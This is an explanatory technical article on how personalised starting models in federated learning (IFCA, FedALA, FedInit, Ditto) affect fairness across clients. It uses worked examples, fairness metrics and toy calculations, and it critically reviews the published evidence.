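# Personalised initialization in federated learning and fairness between clients

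## Federated learning, uneven data and unequal results

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the updated parameters to a central server, which merges the copies. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, FedAvg. Commercial use followed within a few years. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) lists applications including next-word prediction on Google's mobile keyboard, Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier, fraud detection in finance, and drug discovery.

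Clients' data are rarely alike, and a merged model can perform well on average but poorly for some of the clients that helped train it. Client fairness is how evenly performance is spread across clients. The general remedy is personalisation, which gives each client its own model. Personalised initialization is a narrower method that changes only the parameters from which clients start local training, giving different clients different starting parameters based on their data or earlier local models. Few experiments vary only the starting parameters, so results about "personalisation" often do not show how much of the effect came from initialization.

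### One round of FedAvg

Training begins when the server creates a first set of parameters, $w_0$. It then repeats the following round, often hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends each of them the current global model, $w_t$.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of its own examples, nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, and moves on to the next batch. It makes one or more passes over its data.
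3. The client sends its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples.

In symbols, if $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in round $t$ and client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\;w_{t+1}^{k}$$

If two clients take part, one with 900 examples and one with 100, their models enter the average with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

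The starting model changes during training. In the first round it is $w_0$, usually a set of random numbers that is the same for every client. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. When the networks had started from different random numbers, the averaged model was bad. When they had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network did. Two unrelated random draws are an extreme case, but the experiment shows a risk in giving clients different starting models while the server still averages their parameters.

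In every later round, all clients again start from the same model, which is now the latest global model. What a client learned in an earlier round survives only to the extent that it entered the average. In plain FedAvg, the global model affects a client's local training only through this starting point, so nothing pulls the client's model back towards the others while it trains.

After the last round, each client can use the finished global model as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on its own data with no more communication or averaging. *Motley*, a benchmark for personalised federated learning (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), tested fine-tuning the whole network and fine-tuning only its last layer. In both versions all clients started from the same parameters, so findings about FedAvg followed by fine-tuning concern personalisation from a shared start. They are evidence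 about tailored starts only if the experiment also fine-tunes from a different starting model and compares the results.

How often clients can take part limits which initializations are possible. According to Wang and colleagues, a server training across phones can typically reach less than 1% of them at a given moment, and a phone may take part only once in the whole of training. A dozen hospitals can all join every round. An initialization that relies on a client's earlier local models therefore suits the hospitals much better, because it works only if the client comes back.

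### How clients' data differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples look like a random sample from one common pool. Federated data are usually non-IID. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) lists five ways they can depart from IID, and *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) still builds on that list.

Clients' inputs may differ even when the right answer for any given input is the same, as when people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. The proportions of labels may differ, since kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia or from zoos and hardly anywhere else. A single label may cover things that look different, such as houses around the world or parked cars with and without snow. The same input may call for different labels, because people disagree about the sentiment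 of a sentence and finish the same phrase with different words. Some clients also hold far more data than others.

The fourth kind, in which clients want opposite labels for the same input, is the hardest for fairness. Any single model must be wrong for one of those clients unless its input also identifies the client, so some form of personalisation may be essential. If clients differ only in their inputs, one model can in principle learn the rule they share, and Kairouz and colleagues suggest that a single global model may be appropriate. Intermediate cases are common. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a federation of urban and rural hospitals in which training for accuracy on urban patients may produce internal features that represent rural patients poorly.

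Most public image collections aren't divided into clients, so experimenters have to create the division themselves. McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had only two digits. Experimenters now usually use a Dirichlet split, which lets them adjust the degree of skew. A Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of shares that add up to one. The experimenter draws one set for each client, say 60% cats, 30% lorries and 10% frogs, and assigns images in those proportions.

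Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. They drew each client's class shares $q$ from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the class mix of the whole collection and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. A very large $\alpha$ gives all clients nearly the same mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class. With ten equally common classes, the chance that two images picked at random from one client show the same class is on average about 11% at $\alpha=100$, close to the 10% for identical clients, and 70% at $\alpha=0.5$.

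Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ shrank. With five of the 100 clients taking part per round, FedAvg dropped to around 35%, against 86% for a model trained on the pooled data. When the server also carried over part of its previous updates (momentum), accuracy stayed above 75%. Much of the loss therefore came from the training procedure rather than from a conflict between the clients' needs. However, the experiment does not measure fairness between clients, because Hsu and colleagues scored a single shared model on a single balanced test set.

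Values of $\alpha$ are not directly comparable between papers. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the ten classes, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) assigns the full $\alpha$ to every class. With ten classes, its setting of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 5 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues. The paper describes this setting as severe, but it produces a same-class figure of only 25%. Other recent experiments use a wide range of values. *FedPCD* (2026), for example, reports results at 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

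A Dirichlet split also imitates only one of the five kinds of difference between clients, the proportions of labels. Every client still labels a cat as a cat, so the split never creates the contradictory labels that make a single model impossible. It can also make personalisation look more effective than it is. Kairouz and colleagues point out that a client whose images all belong to one class can score perfectly by always giving the same answer, and a model fine-tuned and tested on skewed data may gain partly by learning which labels are frequent. Wang and colleagues recommend such splits for controlled studies of heterogeneity, but caution against treating them as realistic federations. Iacob, Gusmão and Lane (2023), in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*, found that fairness-oriented training had much less effect on a Dirichlet-split CIFAR-10 than on text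 from real Reddit users, and suggested that differences may have to be meaningful, not artificially imposed, before large effects appear.

### Why averaging favours common and data-rich clients

FedAvg is designed to minimise the average error over all examples. This average is $\sum_k (n_k/n)F_k(w)$, where $F_k(w)$ is the average error of model $w$ on client $k$'s data, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ has, and $n$ is the total number of examples. A client with few examples therefore has little effect on this sum.

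Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$. The best value is $w=0$ for three clients with 300 examples each and $w=1$ for a fourth with 100 examples. Each client's error is the squared distance between $w$ and its best value. If every client trains until it reaches its best value and the server weights the results by amount of data, the average is $0.9\times 0+0.1\times 1=0.1$. The error is then 0.01 for each of the three clients and 0.81 for the fourth. If the server instead weights all clients equally, the average rises to 0.25 and the fourth client's error falls to about 0.56. This is still nine times the error of each of the others, because three of the four clients have the same best value. Further rounds don't change either average, because each client returns its best value every time.

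Fine-tuning can help in this toy case. If each client starts at 0.1 and moves halfway to its own best value, the fourth client's error drops from 0.81 to about 0.20. But real clients must estimate their best value from limited data, and the client that the average fits worst may have the fewest examples.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) measured how much results differ between clients under the ordinary objective. The figures below are for one shared global model without personalisation. Vehicle is a classification task on data from a network of sensors, Sent140 involves predicting the sentiment of tweets, and Shakespeare involves predicting the next character in the lines of a speaking role.

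| Dataset | Average accuracy (%) | Worst tenth of clients (%) | Best tenth of clients (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 87.3 | 43.0 | 95.7 | 291 |
| Sent140 | 65.1 | 15.9 | 100.0 | 697 |
| Shakespeare | 51.1 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 82 |

On Vehicle, accuracy is 87.3% on average but 43.0% for the worst tenth of clients. Averaging may not explain the whole gap, because some clients' data are harder to predict under any model. Chance also plays a part, since Wu and colleagues count only 23 clients in the Vehicle data, which makes the worst tenth two or three sensors. The 15.9% on Sent140 is far below what guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give, which may be because some accounts have only a handful of test tweets.

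### Measuring the gaps

Li and colleagues call one model fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across clients, and later work such as *FedGA* (2025) uses the same definition. The definition does not require identical accuracy, which would make little sense when clients' tasks differ in difficulty. It also does not cover how a model treats demographic groups within one client's data.

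An invented case with four clients shows how the measures work. Each entry is the accuracy on that client's own test data.

| Model | Client A | Client B | Client C | Client D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Model trained only on the client's own data | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Global model after fine-tuning | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The variance of accuracy is the average squared distance from the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k(a_k-\bar a)^2$, where $a_k$ is client $k$'s accuracy, $\bar a$ is the mean and $n$ is now the number of clients. For the global model, the mean is 0.825 and the variance is about 0.017. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret. Here it is 0.13, or 13 percentage points. Both measures are lower when the clients' accuracies are closer together, but neither depends on whether those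 accuracies are high or low.

Worst-tenth accuracy is the average accuracy of the 10% of clients with the lowest scores. With only four clients, it is the lowest score, here 0.60. It directly measures results for the clients a fairness measure is supposed to protect, but it excludes all other clients.

Jain's index originated in the study of how networks share resources among users. It divides the squared sum of the accuracies by $n$ times the sum of their squares:

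$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_k a_k\right)^2}{n\sum_k a_k^2}$$

For the global model the sum is 3.3 and the sum of squares is $3\times 0.81+0.36=2.79$. The index is therefore $10.89/11.16$, or about 0.976, where 1 means perfect equality, although client D is 30 points behind. *Benchmarking Mutual Information-based Loss Functions in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that the index depends on the ratio of the standard deviation $\sigma$ to the mean $\bar a$. It equals $1/(1+(\sigma/\bar a)^2)$, and squaring a ratio well below one makes it tiny, so the index stays close to 1. The same arithmetic gives roughly 0.96 for the Vehicle figures above. Small differences in the second or third decimal can therefore reflect large differences between clients.

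An advantage of the index is that multiplying every accuracy by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so, as *FedPCD* notes, it does not grow with the level of accuracy as the standard deviation does. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) lists it as a standard measure, along with average accuracy. The result depends heavily on which quantity the index is computed from, so readers still need to check this. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) defines the index over the clients' objective functions instead of their accuracies, and gives its range as 0 to 1, although the true minimum for $n$ clients is $1/n$. Computed from the four clients' error rates (0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4), the index is 0.645.

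Unlike these measures, relative accuracy takes into account what a client could have achieved alone. Iacob and colleagues define it as the client's accuracy with the federated or adapted model minus its accuracy with a model trained only on its own data. With the global model, client D is the worst served of the four but still gains from taking part, with a relative accuracy of +0.10. Client C has an accuracy of 0.90 but a relative accuracy of −0.02, so it would do better on its own. Yu and colleagues reported real cases of this kind in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020), where participants with accurate local models gained nothing from the federated model until they adapted it to their own data.

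The share of harmed clients uses another baseline, each client's own accuracy before personalisation. Wu and colleagues count the clients whose test accuracy falls afterwards. They split each test client's examples in half, personalise on one half and test on the other. The count treats a loss of 20 points the same as a loss of a fraction of a point. It is also sensitive to chance, because one changed answer on a test set of 20 examples moves accuracy by 5 points.

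In the hypothetical example, fine-tuning raises client D's score from 0.60 to 0.70 and cuts the standard deviation from 13 points to about 9, but client C's score drops from 0.90 to 0.88, so 25% of the clients are harmed. All four clients started fine-tuning from the same global model. Starting each client from a model suited to its own data could narrow these gaps or widen them.

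## How a client gets its own starting model, and when it matters

Jadhav and Kaur (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Model Initialization Techniques Ensuring Efficient Federated Learning*, list several ways to tailor a client's starting model: using statistics of the client's own data, a model pre-trained for its domain, or a model tuned for a group of similar clients. They expect tailored starts to make results more equitable, but warn that varied starting points complicate the server's averaging. In their account, clients receive these starts once, before federated training begins. Under plain FedAvg, such a start affects only a client's first round, because the next global model overwrites it. IFCA, FedALA and FedInit instead compute a new start in every round.

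### IFCA: start from the cluster model that fits best

*An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA). The paper assumes that clients fall into $k$ groups, such as people who read news about politics, sport or fashion, and that nobody knows in advance which group each client belongs to. Methods that prepare one shared starting model for every client to fine-tune, including those based on meta-learning, rely on the clients' data being similar. Ghosh and colleagues argue that such a model may suit clients badly if their groups differ sharply.

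The server therefore keeps $k$ models, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, and each round runs as follows:

1. The server picks some clients and sends each of them all $k$ cluster models.
2. Each client computes the average loss of every model on its own training data, $F_i(\theta_j)$, and chooses the model with the lowest loss: $\hat j=\arg\min_j F_i(\theta_j)$.
3. The client trains the chosen model for a few steps and sends it back, along with the number of the cluster it came from.
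4. For each cluster, the server averages only the models that started from that cluster's model.

If three cluster models have losses of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 on a client's data, the client starts from the second because it has the lowest loss. The client repeats the test whenever it takes part, so it can move to another cluster. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) explicitly writes this step as an initialization, in which the client sets its parameters equal to those of the chosen cluster model and then trains.

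In IFCA, Ghosh and colleagues give every client in a cluster the same weight when averaging. Later descriptions of IFCA, such as *Adaptive Expert Models for Personalization in Federated Learning* (2022), weight clients by their number of examples. The choice affects fairness because weighting by examples lets clients with more data dominate a cluster model, as they do the global model in FedAvg.

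Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA on federations with obvious clusters. They rotated handwritten digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and gave each client images with a single rotation. With 4,800 clients holding 50 images each, IFCA averaged 94.2% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for one global model and 63.3% for models trained on one client's data. When each client held 200 images, the models trained alone improved to 80% and IFCA's lead over the global model shrank from 7.5 points to 5.5. On CIFAR-10 photographs, either upright or upside down, IFCA reached 81.5% and the global model 77.9%.

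IFCA changes both a client's starting model and which clients' models the server averages together. The experiment does not separate the two effects, so these gains cannot be credited to the starting model alone. The accuracies are averages over clients, and the rotations created clusters of equal size, so the results do not show how a small group would fare.

The theory does deal with group size. For linear models, and with every client taking part in every round, Ghosh and colleagues proved a limit on how far a cluster model can be from its ideal parameters after one round. If the distance is $e$ before the round and $e^{+}$ after it, then with high probability

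$$e^{+}\le\frac{e}{2}+E_{\text{data}}+E_{\text{choice}},\qquad E_{\text{data}}=\frac{C}{p}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 d}{m n'}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $m$ the number of clients, $n'$ the number of examples each client uses in each step of the round, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in the data. The smallest cluster contains a fraction $p$ of the clients, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the data.

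The first term halves the existing error each round. The other two limit how low the bound can go. $E_{\text{data}}$ comes from estimating a model with limited data, and it grows fivefold if the smallest cluster shrinks from half of the clients to a tenth. $E_{\text{choice}}$ comes from clients that choose the wrong cluster. It shrinks exponentially as each client gets more examples, and faster when the clusters are further apart relative to the noise. The bound applies to every cluster at once, so a small cluster weakens the guarantee for all of them. This does not prove that members of the smallest cluster do worse than others.

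The result also requires each cluster model to start close to its cluster's ideal parameters, within a quarter of the smallest distance between any two clusters' ideal parameters. Ghosh and colleagues found that random starting values with a few restarts were enough for linear models in practice. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) adds a step in which the server groups clients by a similarity matrix before creating the cluster models.

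Some federations have no clear clusters of clients. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from many writers, a method similar to IFCA beat a single global model, but several methods that did not use clusters did better still. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the writers may not form clear groups.

### FedALA: keep part of the client's last model

At the beginning of a FedAvg round, the client discards its last local model and replaces it with the global one. *FedALA* (2022) proposed mixing the two instead. The name stands for federated learning with adaptive local aggregation. In the notation of Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning in the Wild*, lightly simplified, client $i$ starts round $t$ from

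$$\hat w_i^{t}=w_i^{t-1}+\theta_i\odot\left(w^{t}-w_i^{t-1}\right)$$

where $w^t$ is the global model, $w_i^{t-1}$ is the client's last local model, and $\odot$ means that each parameter has its own weight in $\theta_i$. This $\theta_i$ is a set of mixing weights, unlike the cluster models that IFCA writes with the same letter. A weight of 1 takes the global value and a weight of 0 keeps the client's own. With the global parameter at 1.0, the local one at 1.5 and a weight of 0.3, the start is $1.5+0.3\times(1.0-1.5)=1.35$. *FedALA* restricts the weights to the range from 0 to 1, so each starting value always lies between the global and local ones.

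The client learns the weights from its own data. It holds both models fixed and adjusts $\theta_i$ by gradient descent until the mixture has a low loss, then fixes the weights and trains the mixed model as usual. In the example, a client whose data favoured a value of 1.35 would learn a weight of 0.3. Clients train the weights fully at first, then update them with one pass over the data per round.

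The mixing applies only to the top layers of the network. The client takes the lower layers unchanged from the global model because, as Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues explain, they hold more generic features. In the first round, no client has an earlier model, so all clients start alike.

A possible weakness is that the client chooses its weights using data that its last local model was trained on. If the client has very few examples, that model may have memorised them, and its loss on them will be low even if it works poorly on new cases. The learned weights would then favour the local model too strongly.

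The evidence for FedALA is mainly average accuracy. *FedALA* reports that on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with a Dirichlet setting of 0.5, fine-tuning the global model gave lower average accuracy than plain FedAvg, while FedALA gave higher. This comparison is useful because fine-tuning and FedALA both personalise the model, but only FedALA tailors the starting model. However, the paper's margins of error describe variation across five repeated runs, not the spread between clients.

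Comparisons with other personalised methods are less informative about the effect of the starting model. In *Personalized Federated Learning Techniques*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested ten such methods on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, divided among 20 clients. On the harder of the two splits of the clothing pictures, FedALA reached 98%, while one of two non-personalised baselines reached 87%. But eight of the other nine methods also reached 98%, including some that keep part of the network private to each client. Almost any personalisation worked well on this task, so the result cannot show that FedALA's starting model was responsible for its score.

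Khan and colleagues also found FedALA the fastest method. On the same split, it finished 200 rounds in 1,130 seconds, against 2,129 for that baseline. This is surprising, because a FedALA round does everything a FedAvg round does and also trains the weights. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues list this extra computation as a drawback. The timing may reflect differences in the software more than in the methods.

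### FedInit: start on the far side of the global model

Sun, Shen and Tao (2023), in *Understanding How Consistency Works in Federated Learning via Stage-wise Relaxed Initialization*, introduced FedInit, which uses the same two models as FedALA but moves in the opposite direction. The client starts from

$$w_{i,0}^{t}=w^{t}+\beta\left(w^{t}-w_{i,K}^{t-1}\right)$$

where $w_{i,K}^{t-1}$ is the client's last local model, after $K$ steps of training, and $\beta$ is a small positive number that is the same for all clients. With the global parameter at 1.0, the local one at 1.5 and $\beta=0.1$, the start is $1.0+0.1\times(1.0-1.5)=0.95$. The client begins slightly further from its own last model than the global model is.

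Starting each client further from its own solution is meant to counter client drift, in which local models move apart during training because the clients' data lead to different solutions. After the same amount of training, each client's model ends up closer to the others, so the server averages models that are more similar.

The table shows the effect for two clients, A and B, when the global parameter is 1.0. The last local model and the best value are both 1.5 for client A and both 0.5 for client B. Local training moves each client halfway from its starting value to its best value.

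| Method | A starts at | A ends at | B starts at | B ends at | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| FedALA, weight 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.425 | 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.85 |
| FedInit, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.95 | 1.225 | 1.05 | 0.775 | 0.45 |

The average of A and B is 1.0 under every method because the example is symmetric, but the methods differ in how far each client's model moves towards its own data. FedALA leaves both clients closer to their best values, which helps if each will use its own model. FedInit leaves both further away, which makes sense only if the goal is a better shared model. Both starting models can be called personalised, but they serve different aims and need different tests.

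After the last round, FedInit returns a single set of global parameters. Each client's tailored start is a temporary aid to training, and no client keeps a model of its own. A method's name does not always indicate whether it is being used to train one shared model or a separate model for each client. For example, Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues included FedALA in a benchmark of how well algorithms produce one general model for detecting network attacks.

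Shen, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Personalized Relaxed Initialization in the Federated Learning*, expanded the theory and the experiments. They divided CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 among clients using Dirichlet splits, then changed the colour balance of each client's images to make the clients' data differ more. The figures below are test accuracies of the global model, a ResNet-18 image network, with 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round.

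| Dataset | Dirichlet setting | FedAvg (%) | FedInit (%) | Best of five other methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 83.1 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 44.4 |

FedInit was 1.6 to 6.7 points more accurate than FedAvg across all 16 combinations of dataset, network, split and participation, and it had the highest accuracy in 13 of them. Each round took about 5% longer than with FedAvg but needed no extra communication.

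FedInit differs from FedAvg only in the starting model, so comparing the two isolates its effect. Shen and colleagues also added the same initialization to other methods. SCAFFOLD, which corrects each local step for drift, gained about 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10. FedDyn and FedCM, which counter drift in other ways, changed by about half a point or less, and in several cases fell. An initialization that corrects drift apparently adds little when the training method already does so.

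A negative $\beta$ places the starting model between the global model and the client's last model, as FedALA does. In most of the tests by Shen and colleagues, this increased the distance between local models and lowered the global model's accuracy. This does not contradict the results for FedALA, because a start that improves clients' own models can make the average of those models worse.

These experiments don't show whether FedInit is fair to clients. The main results don't include accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients, variance across clients or any other measure of spread between them, and the margins of error reflect variation between three repeated runs. A four-point rise in average accuracy could come mostly from the clients served worst or mostly from those served best. Shen and colleagues also track what they call divergence, the average squared distance between clients'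 parameters and the global ones, but clients can have similar parameters and still get very different accuracy.

FedInit also depends on how recently a client took part. Each client keeps its local model from the last round it joined, so the correction may rely on a model many rounds old. In half of the tests, 10 of 200 clients take part in each round, so a client waits 20 rounds on average between turns.

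### A toy model with ten clients

None of these experiments measures gaps between clients directly, but a small calculation can help show when a tailored start would narrow them. Suppose ten clients each estimate the mean of their own data. The true mean is 0 for eight of them and 1 for the other two. Each client has $n$ samples, each equal to the client's true mean plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each client's model is a single number, and the client's error is the expected squared distance between that number and its true mean.

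The global start is the average of all ten clients' samples, which is 0.2 in expectation. The variance of this average is $\sigma^2/(10n)$, so the error is $0.2^2+\sigma^2/(10n)$ for the majority and $0.8^2+\sigma^2/(10n)$ for the minority. The variance cancels in the difference, so the gap is $0.64-0.04=0.60$ regardless of how many samples the clients have or how noisy they are.

A cluster start is the average of the samples from clients with the same true mean. We assume for now that the server can identify which clients share a mean. The average is then unbiased for both groups, and the only error comes from noise. Its variance is $\sigma^2/(8n)$ for the majority and $\sigma^2/(2n)$ for the minority, which has fewer clients to average over.

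| Data | Start | Majority error | Minority error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 samples each, noise variance 1 | Global | 0.045 | 0.645 | 0.60 |
| 20 samples each, noise variance 1 | Cluster | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 1 sample each, noise variance 4 | Global | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| 1 sample each, noise variance 4 | Cluster | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

When data is plentiful and fairly clean, giving each cluster its own starting model almost removes the gap in error between majority and minority clients. When each client has only one noisy sample, it makes the gap two and a half times as large and nearly doubles the minority's error. The majority also does slightly worse, because its starting model no longer draws on the two clients outside its cluster, which helped average out the noise.

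When $\sigma^2/n$ is below 1.6, cluster starts reduce the error of both groups and narrow the gap between them. Above 1.6, they increase both errors and widen the gap. With a noise variance of 4, cluster starts would therefore help if each client had at least three samples.

Real methods must also discover the groups. Suppose IFCA had found cluster models at 0 and 1. With squared error as the loss, a client chooses the model closer to the average of its own samples, so it chooses wrongly if noise shifts that average by more than 0.5 in the wrong direction. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens to about 1.3% of clients in the setting with 20 samples and 40% in the setting with one. A minority client that wrongly starts at 0 has an error of 1, compared with 0.64 if it had started at 0.2. Small, noisy datasets therefore make a tailored start less useful, both because the cluster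 models are poor and because more clients choose the wrong one.

### When further training erases the start

So far the clients have used their starting models without further training. Now let each client collect $n$ fresh samples and fine-tune by moving halfway from its start to their average. Half of the start's deviation from the true mean survives, and since errors are squared, a quarter of the start's error survives. The client also takes on a quarter of the noise in its own average:

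$$\text{error after fine-tuning}=\tfrac14\times\text{error of the start}+\tfrac14\times\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Fine-tuning on 20 samples with a noise variance of 1 reduces the gap from 0.60 to about 0.15 under the global start, and from 0.02 to about 0.005 under cluster starts. Fine-tuning a shared start therefore provides most of the improvement that a tailored start could have brought. A fair comparison of the starts fine-tunes both the global and cluster models, giving gaps of about 0.15 and 0.005. If only the cluster models were fine-tuned, the comparison would show a drop from 0.60 to about 0.005, and researchers might attribute all of it to the start.

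In the setting with one sample and a noise variance of 4, halfway fine-tuning also cuts the gap under the global start to 0.15. But it does so by raising both groups' errors, the majority's (from 0.44 to 1.11) more than the minority's (from 1.04 to 1.26).

The start matters less as a client trains more. If training leaves a fraction $r$ of the distance between the start and the client's own average, the gap shrinks to $r^2$ times its original size. After three steps that each halve the remaining distance, $r$ is one eighth and the gap falls from 0.60 to about 0.009. If training continues to convergence, every client ends at the average of its own fresh samples with an error of $\sigma^2/n$, and the start has no influence.

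Fine-tuning to convergence can be worse than stopping earlier, because it discards the information from other clients that a good start contains. With 20 samples, convergence gives every client an error of 0.05, which is higher than the errors of the cluster starts before any fine-tuning. A minority client that stops at its lowest expected error reaches about 0.046 from the global start and 0.017 from the cluster start.

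The same reasoning applies to any strongly convex problem, where the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Such a loss has only one minimum, and properly tuned training will reach it from any start. If every client trained to convergence in each round, clients would send the server the same local models under FedAvg, FedALA and FedInit. IFCA would still differ, because the client's choice of cluster also decides which models the server averages together.

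The starting values of IFCA's cluster models can matter even when each client's loss is convex. Suppose the two models start at −5 and 0.5 in the toy example with 20 samples per client. All ten clients are closer to 0.5, so they choose that model and it moves towards 0.2. No client chooses the other model, so it stays at −5 and IFCA becomes equivalent to FedAvg. Choosing clusters while training their models is a non-convex problem, so Ghosh and colleagues had to assume good initial cluster models.

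A deep network's training loss has many minima. Some are equivalent, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. Others can fit the training examples equally well but give different predictions on new ones. The solution that training reaches depends on the starting model, so the start can affect a client's test accuracy even after its training loss has stopped falling. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two networks with different random starts, which is consistent with the networks having reached different minima.

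Federated clients also tend to train briefly between rounds. In the IFCA experiments, clients took ten local steps on the rotated digits, and Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues let most of their methods make a single pass over the local data. A start has more influence under these conditions. The theory of Shen and colleagues contains a similar effect: FedInit multiplies an upper bound on the gap between training and test error by

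$$\left(\frac{1}{1+2\beta}\right)^{1/(1+cKL)}$$

where $K$ is the number of local steps, $c$ sets the learning rate and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. With $\beta=0.1$, the bound falls by about 9% if $cKL=1$ but by less than 2% if $cKL=9$. This is a statement about a guarantee, and actual errors may behave differently.

Even when rounds are short, tailored starts can make a lasting difference over many rounds, because each one affects the next average. In one test with 100 clients and a Dirichlet setting of 0.1, FedInit reached a target accuracy in 172 rounds, while FedAvg took 371. After all 500 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 with the same split, FedInit's ResNet-18 model was still 3.4 points more accurate than FedAvg's, so the tailored starts had improved the final model as well as sped up training.

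## The case that tailored starts narrow the gaps between clients

A global model settles close to the data that most clients share, so the clients it serves worst tend to be those whose data lie furthest from the average. They also have the most to gain from a model of their own, and the gains differ greatly when error grows with the square of the distance. In the earlier one-parameter example, moving all four clients halfway from the average to their best values lowers the outlying client's error by about 0.61, roughly 80 times the reduction for each of the others, which is less than 0.01.

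A tailored start covers part of that distance before local training begins. This should matter most to clients with too little data or too few training steps to cover it alone. A start built from similar clients' models also contains information missing from a client's own data, and fine-tuning a distant global model may never recover that information. In the toy model with ten clients, cluster starts almost closed the gap when data were plentiful.

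Jadhav and Kaur write that client-specific initialization addresses fairness and bias, "promoting better equity by tailoring models to each client's personalized data". Their survey contains no experiment, and they cite no study to support this statement. They recommend comparing initializations by convergence speed, communication, computing load, scalability, robustness and compatibility with other algorithms. None of these measures how evenly accuracy is spread across clients, so a study that followed their advice would not test their claim. Most of the relevant evidence concerns personal models in general.

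### Ditto: a personal model tied to the global one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed that each client keep a personal model $v_k$ alongside the global model $w^*$. The client chooses $v_k$ to minimise

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left\lVert v_k-w^*\right\rVert^2$$

The first term is the average loss on the client's own data, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the global model. With $\lambda=0$ the client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows, its personal model approaches the global one.

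In each round of Ditto, a participating client trains a copy of the global model and returns it to the server, as in FedAvg. It also takes some steps on its personal model, each lowering the loss on the client's own data while pulling the parameters back towards the current global model. The personal model never leaves the client, so the server's average is the same as it would be without Ditto.

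Ditto does include a kind of tailored start, since each client resumes training from its own last personal model, but that start does not determine the result. Li and colleagues point out that on strongly convex problems, a client could instead wait for the finished global model, fine-tune it under the same penalty and reach the same solution. With neural networks, they found that training the global and personal models together beat fine-tuning afterwards when a fifth of the clients sent corrupted updates. But that test measured average accuracy under attack, not the gaps between clients.

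Their theory concerns linear problems. Suppose that the clients' ideal parameters are scattered around a common centre with variance $\tau^2$, and that each client has $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The penalty that gives the lowest expected test error is then

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}$$

A client should stay closer to the global model when its data are few or noisy, and further from it when clients truly differ. If the model is a single number, the personal model is a weighted average in which the client's own estimate has weight 1 and the global model has weight $\lambda$. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau^2=0.25$, a client with four examples should use $\lambda=1$, which puts its model halfway between the two. A client with 100 examples should use $\lambda=0.04$ and rely almost entirely on its own data.

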